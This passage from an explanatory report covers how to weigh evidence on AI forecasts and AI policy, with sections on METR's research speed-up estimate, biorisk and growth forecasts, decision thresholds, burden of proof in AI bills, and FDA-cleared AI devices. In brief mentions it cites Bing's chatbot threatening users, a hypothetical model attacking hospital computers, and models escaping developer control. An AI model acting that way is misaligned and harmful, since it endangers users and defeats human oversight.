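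Inferences from METR's figure also magnify its uncertainty. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers if it has doubled the pace of overall progress. Because progress depends on training compute as well as algorithms, Cotra estimates that algorithms must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms requires both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labor must be the square of that algorithmic speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises it to perhaps 10 because new ideas get harder to find.

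Squaring magnifies any disagreement about how much faster algorithms are improving. If they were improving only 1.5 times as fast, squaring would give a labor speed-up of 2.25. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, calls the estimate very uncertain. Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12, close to her figure, but such reports are too weak to confirm it.

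Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The second prediction requires each improvement in AI to bring about the next one fast enough, even without more computing power.

Other people shortened their forecasts that month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and cites METR's assessment among other evidence. Forecasts that rely on the same assessment do not independently confirm each other, but Patel's argument from AI's progress in mathematics is a separate reason for a shorter forecast.

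### Why Ege Erdil expects a longer wait

The researcher Ege Erdil debated Kokotajlo in late November. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Their odds, about 1 to 4 and better than 1 to 1, differ by at least a factor of four. Both thought the difference was not huge and that either figure called for serious planning.

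Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. This isn't directly comparable with the 2027 forecast, because full automation covers far more than AI research and the 2027 forecast is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development.

Erdil has put more weight on the limits of research labor. In an interview with Patel in April 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu argued that past progress had depended on enormous increases in computing power. They said automated researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas, so adding more of them might not speed up progress much. They also stressed that AI still lacked many abilities needed for ordinary jobs. Kokotajlo's group gives more weight to recent trends inside AI companies, especially the speed-up that METR measured.

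Evidence about bottlenecks would therefore help settle the disagreement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding counts against Erdil's 2025 argument, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding. Experiments would provide more direct evidence that outsiders could check if they gave automated researchers different amounts of computing power and measured how quickly they improved a model.

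### Forecasts of biological risk

Forecasts of biological risk also depend on several inferences, and the Active Site trial tested one of them. Before the trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so within months.

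The fivefold increase is based on the assumption that a model that does well on the test would also help people carry out an attack. The Active Site trial is some evidence against that assumption, because high-scoring models did not make most beginners competent in the laboratory.

In an invented example, a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a model with such a score would help attackers substantially, and that this help would add 2 percentage points to the yearly risk. The expected increase is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 points, which added to a baseline of 0.3% gives the experts' 1.5%. If the forecaster lowers the 60% to 30% because of the trial, the expected increase falls to 0.6 points and the total risk to 0.9%.

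The trial does not justify returning the forecast all the way to 0.3%. It tested older models on beginners, while SecureBio expects the first attackers to be more skilled. A trial with biology graduates and current models would give more direct evidence about such attackers.

### Estimates of economic growth

Economists often estimate AI's effect on growth by multiplying the share of work it affects by the saving on that work. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu of MIT used this method to estimate the gain in American productivity over ten years:

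1. AI could affect tasks that account for 19.9% of the economy.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6%.
3. AI would cut labor costs on these tasks by 27%, or total costs by about 14.4%.
4. The overall gain is 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66% over the whole decade.

Because the inputs are multiplied together, an error in any of them changes the result in the same proportion. The 23% is especially weak because it comes from a study of computer vision, such as software that inspects products, which is indirect evidence about language models. If companies used AI for all of the affected tasks, the gain would be 2.9%. The 27% is an average of results from a trial of writing tasks and the study of customer-support agents described earlier, both of which tested models that are now very old.

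Other economists have reached different results with the same method. Later in 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replaced Acemoglu's inputs with others from the literature and got gains of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. In 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, assumed that AI could substantially affect about 40% of the economy. It estimated that AI would raise productivity and output by 1.5% by 2035, more than twice Acemoglu's figure.

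Anthropic instead used its estimates of time saved in conversations with Claude. In November 2025 it calculated that the models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth if the whole economy adopted them over a decade, or about 20% in total. In January 2026 the company allowed for tasks on which Claude fails, which reduced the estimated gain to roughly 1 point a year. Acemoglu measured total factor productivity, which excludes gains from additional investment, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but this difference explains only a small part of the gap between them.

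Under GRADE's rule for models, Acemoglu's and Anthropic's estimates both have very low certainty, but they probably err in opposite directions. Acemoglu's is probably too low for current AI, because the savings he uses are based on much weaker models and his adoption rate comes from a different technology. Anthropic's estimates of time saved leave out work outside the conversation, so its result is probably too high for the models it studied. Records of how many tasks companies hand over to AI, combined with trials of current models on those tasks, would improve the inputs that matter most.

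## What grading changes in policy decisions

A grade describes how far to trust the evidence, but a decision also depends on what is at stake. *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an American panel on blood clots that said it valued preventing one stroke as much as avoiding three serious bleeds. A reader who weighs strokes and bleeds differently can accept the panel's evidence and still reject its advice. Decisions about AI involve the same kind of judgment, though policymakers seldom state theirs so openly.

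### The decision threshold

Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent a harm of size L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Taking the measure costs C for certain, and not taking it costs p × L on average. The measure is worth taking when C is less than p × L, or:

p > C ÷ L

In a hypothetical example, a developer is about to release a model that might help someone cause $10 billion of damage. Extra safeguards would prevent the damage and cost $20 million, so they are worth buying if the probability of the damage is above 0.2%. The developer puts it at 0.1% and plans to release the model without them. Then a rough test gives a worrying result that is three times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is not. This raises the probability to about 0.3%, so the safeguards become worth buying. The evidence is weak and the model is still almost certainly harmless, but the safeguards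 cost so little compared with the damage that a small change in probability is enough to change the decision.

The formula uses the probability of harm, not the certainty of the evidence. Weak evidence matters because it leaves a wide range of plausible probabilities. Suppose the developer's experts now think the probability is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. The table compares three measures that would each prevent the whole $10 billion harm.

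| Cost of the measure | Threshold | Worth taking at 1%? | Worth taking at 10%? | Value of learning which figure is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.2% | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| $500 million | 5% | No | Yes | $200 million |
| $2 billion | 20% | No | No | Nothing |

Better evidence would change only the decision about the $500 million measure. At the average probability of 5.5%, the developer should take this measure. If the developer could first learn which figure was right, it would pay $500 million if it was the higher one and accept an expected loss of $100 million if it was the lower one, for an average of $300 million. Learning the answer is therefore worth up to $200 million. Waiting for a better study would only delay the decisions about the other two measures.

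The simple rule assumes the measure works. If the safeguards would prevent only half the expected harm, the threshold doubles to 0.4%, and the 0.3% from the rough test no longer justifies them. Evidence that the measure works therefore matters as much as evidence of the danger. C also has to include any harm the measure itself might do. The arrhythmia drugs killed patients even though they had seemed a sensible precaution against sudden death.

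The rule is easy to abuse when L is enormous. If someone claims that a harm would cost a quadrillion dollars, a $20 million measure is worth taking at a probability of 1 in 50 million, and nobody can estimate a probability that small. The costs of many cheap measures also add up. The rule is most useful when people can defend rough figures for all three quantities.

### When GRADE allows a strong recommendation on weak evidence

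GRADE panels normally give only weak recommendations when certainty is low. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains that people who are unsure of a treatment's benefits and harms can rarely be confident that one outweighs the other. Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) describe five exceptions, with medical examples, in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

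| Situation | Medical example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Life is in danger and the treatment might help | Use a more toxic drug that may save people with a severe fungal infection | Cut off a model that seems to be attacking a hospital's computers |
| The benefit is uncertain but the harm is well established | Avoid injections behind the eye in cataract surgery | Reject a tool of unproven value that is known to leak private records |
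| Two options seem equally good and one is clearly safer or cheaper | Treat a stomach lymphoma linked to bacteria with antibiotics, not surgery or radiation | Choose the much cheaper of two models that seem to do a job equally well |
| Two options are known to be equally good and one may be riskier | Do not give thyroid hormones to people with a very mild deficiency | Withhold internet access from an agent that works just as well without it |
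| The benefit is uncertain and the harm may be catastrophic | Do not combine two kinds of blood-thinning drug in stable heart disease | Do not publish the weights of a possibly dangerous model for an uncertain gain |

These exceptions fit the decision threshold. In the first and last, the possible harm is very large compared with the downside of acting. In the other three, at least one side of the comparison is clear enough to settle the choice. The last exception applies only if the benefit is uncertain, so people who think that open weights bring large and proven benefits could reasonably reject it.

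Panels often make strong recommendations from low-quality evidence outside the five situations that justify them. Yao and colleagues examined guidelines from the main American societies for heart disease and cancer, which use their own grading systems. The guidelines contained 908 recommendations based on low-quality evidence, and 354 of these (39%) were strong. Only 66 of the 354 fitted one of the five situations. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* points out that three of the five situations are reasons to advise against a treatment, yet 302 of the 354 strong recommendations favored one. The panels were mostly recommending treatments more firmly than the evidence allowed.

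An AI regulator that wanted similar exceptions could require officials to name which exception they were using and state what evidence would end it. Otherwise, officials could justify almost any rule by saying that the harm may be catastrophic.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 a group of members of Congress urged California's governor to veto SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, partly because they saw little scientific evidence that such models could cause mass casualties. He vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that such demands for evidence can delay rules that society needs, including rules that would produce the missing evidence.

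One of their reasons is that the existing evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and a new kind of disaster has no track record. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. By the calculation used earlier for failed attempts, nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

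Their other main reason is historical. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Industries used such arguments to postpone regulation long after it was needed. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

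The tobacco case is a better argument against ignoring strong evidence than for acting on weak evidence. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that men who smoked had nine to ten times the risk of lung cancer that nonsmokers had. GRADE would initially rate this evidence as low quality because the studies were observational, then raise it two levels to high because the effect was so large. A fixed grading procedure would have made it harder to keep asking for more proof.

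Both cases also involve a selection effect, because people remember warnings that turned out to be right. A less famous warning, about the sweetener saccharin, turned out to be wrong. The FDA proposed a ban in 1977 after saccharin caused bladder tumors in rats, but Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Researchers later found that the tumors arose through a process that does not occur in people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. The evidence was too weak to justify an expensive ban but arguably good enough for an inexpensive label, so the mistake did much less harm than it could have.

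Casper and colleagues similarly distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food safety, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 process measures, including registration of powerful models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one. In the example with the $500 million measure, a process rule that revealed the right probability would be worth up to $200 million, even if it prevented no harm directly.

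The paper was partly a reply to a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 colleagues wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to AI companies. Such ties are a reason to examine the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong. Read literally, the argument is also consistent with the decision threshold, since a more burdensome policy does require a higher probability of harm.

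The case for waiting is strongest when a rule would be expensive, hard to reverse or aimed at the wrong problem. Supporters of evidence-based policy want to know the marginal risk, meaning how much danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. The Active Site trial measured this by giving its comparison group internet access. Supporters also favor defenses that work whether or not attackers use AI, such as stricter checks by companies that sell biological materials. These checks can be worth their cost even if AI adds little risk.

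The two camps now recommend many of the same process rules. Supporters of evidence-based policy have called for testing before release, more disclosure by companies and legal protection for outside researchers. They have also proposed "if-then" rules, which state in advance what will happen if a given danger appears. People who disagree about whether the danger will appear can still agree on such a rule. The camps still disagree, mostly about how much process rules cost and how long governments should wait before adopting substantive ones.

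Policymakers need someone to judge when the evidence is good enough. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that no established body does this for AI and proposes that NeurIPS, the field's largest research conference, take on the role. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose experts meet repeatedly, express uncertainty in standard terms and record their disagreements. A conference that relies heavily on funding from AI companies would have an obvious conflict of interest, but Bommasani thinks NeurIPS could manage it.

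Regulators get much of their evidence from public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. Citations are only a proxy for useful evidence. One unpublished test result from a developer could be more useful than 20 references, but the comments show little sign that companies are volunteering what they know.

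### The cost of false alarms

At a 1% probability of harm, the $20 million safeguards would prove unnecessary 99 times out of 100. Always buying them would still be worthwhile, because 100 rounds cost $2 billion and prevent one $10 billion disaster on average. But to the public, the policy would look like a long series of false alarms, and regulators might lose the support they need to continue it.

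Blocking a widely used model disrupts customers far more than adding safeguards does, whether or not the danger is real. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export control law. Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* quotes Anthropic's statement that, to comply, it had to disable both models for all its customers.

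Two critics of the order, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, predicted in a post that unexplained interventions would make companies delay new models and deprive the public of useful tools (quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*). This is plausible but hard to test. Anthropic had released newer versions of Fable by the fall, though other companies may have reacted differently. If officials had to publish the estimated harm, its probability and the downsides of acting, critics would at least have something specific to dispute.

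### Who has to prove what

When evidence is too weak to settle a question, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. This matters a great deal for dangerous capabilities, because developers can rarely show that a model lacks them and governments can rarely show that a disaster is coming.

| Rule | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | The developer must rule out a dangerous capability | Stronger safeguards apply |
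| EU code of practice | The developer must judge the risks acceptable | The developer should not release the model |
| California's transparency law | The developer must publish its safety plans and risk assessments | The release can go ahead |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government must convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk | The release can go ahead |
| US advertising law | The advertiser must have evidence before it makes a claim | The advertiser should not make the claim |

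Some company frameworks put the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people make biological weapons, though it had not established that it could. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. The main drawback was that filters would block some legitimate questions about biology, which is a small harm compared with an epidemic. The Active Site trial later found that such models did not make most beginners competent, but even a small chance of helping an attacker could justify the precautions. The weakness of these frameworks is that the company writes the rule, runs the tests and can change either.

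The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, makes this kind of commitment more formal. Companies that sign it agree to assess the most serious risks and to go ahead only if they judge those risks acceptable, with a safety margin. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in the most strictly regulated group, and a developer that disagrees has to supply the arguments. The European Commission can request further safeguards if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", even if it cannot show that a disaster is imminent, and can fine a developer that refuses.

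California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and consists almost entirely of procedural requirements. Large developers must publish a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law does not let the state block a model on the grounds that the evidence of its safety is poor. Outsiders get more material to grade, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

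The federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would put most of the burden of proof on the government. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators.

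Courts in civil cases usually ask whether something is more likely than not. If a judge applied that test to the harm itself, the government would need to show a probability above 50%. That is 250 times the 0.2% at which the $20 million safeguards in the earlier example were worth taking. A judge might instead ask only whether a serious risk existed, which would be much easier to show. The word "imminent" would still be an obstacle, because trials of how much a model helps attackers can take a year.

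The court would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft contains no instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The judge would have explicit instructions to count C in the formula, while L would matter mainly for whether the case met the minimum. The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53.

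Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but they could certify themselves and take payment from the developer, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill, would set standards for evaluators. Independent evaluation would do little to improve a developer's grade for risk of bias if the developer could choose the most lenient evaluator.

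The June order showed that officials could make a company withdraw its models without publicly proving anything, so there is a reasonable argument for having a judge check that power. But a law could involve a judge and still require less proof, or it could allow a short pause on weak evidence and require stronger evidence to extend it. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had itself called in June for mandatory independent testing and for government power to block or delay dangerous models. After the draft leaked, the company said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

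American law is stricter about advertising AI models than about releasing them. No general federal rule requires evidence that a model is safe before release, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they publish them. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised a program for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found only 53% accuracy on general writing because the program was designed for academic texts. Workado agreed to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. If a company contests such a case, the FTC still has to prove that the evidence was missing or inadequate, but this is much easier than proving that a product will cause a disaster.

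### What clearance certifies for medical AI

With medical devices, a regulator can require evidence of one thing while buyers assume it has evidence of another. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) reports a search for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025.

| Stage | Devices | Share of all devices |
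|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested mainly on outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate outcome, 32 had company sponsors, and 25 had fewer than 500 participants.

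Most AI-enabled medical devices cleared by the FDA reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* puts the share at 96.7% of 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Clearance certifies that the device is about as safe and effective as the earlier one for its stated use, not that patients live longer or feel better, and it may not involve any new tests on patient data. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of the devices it studied reported no clinical testing and relied on their similarity to earlier products.

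The comparison can also form a chain. If device C is equivalent to B, and B to A, then a lack of outcome evidence for A carries over to B and C. Small differences can also add up. If each new device were allowed to detect 2% fewer cancers than the one before, the fifth successor would detect about 10% fewer than the original.

The figure of three devices is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed trials that manufacturers did not register or the summaries did not mention. The review of AI radiology products sold in Europe, described earlier, found peer-reviewed studies for 66% of them, but it counted any published study, including simple tests of accuracy, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The American review also did not compare AI devices with devices without AI, which often use the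 same regulatory route. It is good evidence that AI devices rarely have public evidence about patient outcomes, but not that they are worse supported than other devices or that they don't work.

Not every device needs an outcome trial. If software only makes a scan faster without changing the image, a good technical test may be enough. If it decides which patients a doctor sees first, a mistake could be fatal, and the case for a trial is much stronger. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that after clearance every device should go through a trial of at least 2,000 people that measures patient outcomes. Even that could be too small, because a trial would need about 13,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 5% to 4%. Regulators could get more useful evidence by requiring a few large trials of the devices with the most influence over treatment than 1,357 small ones.
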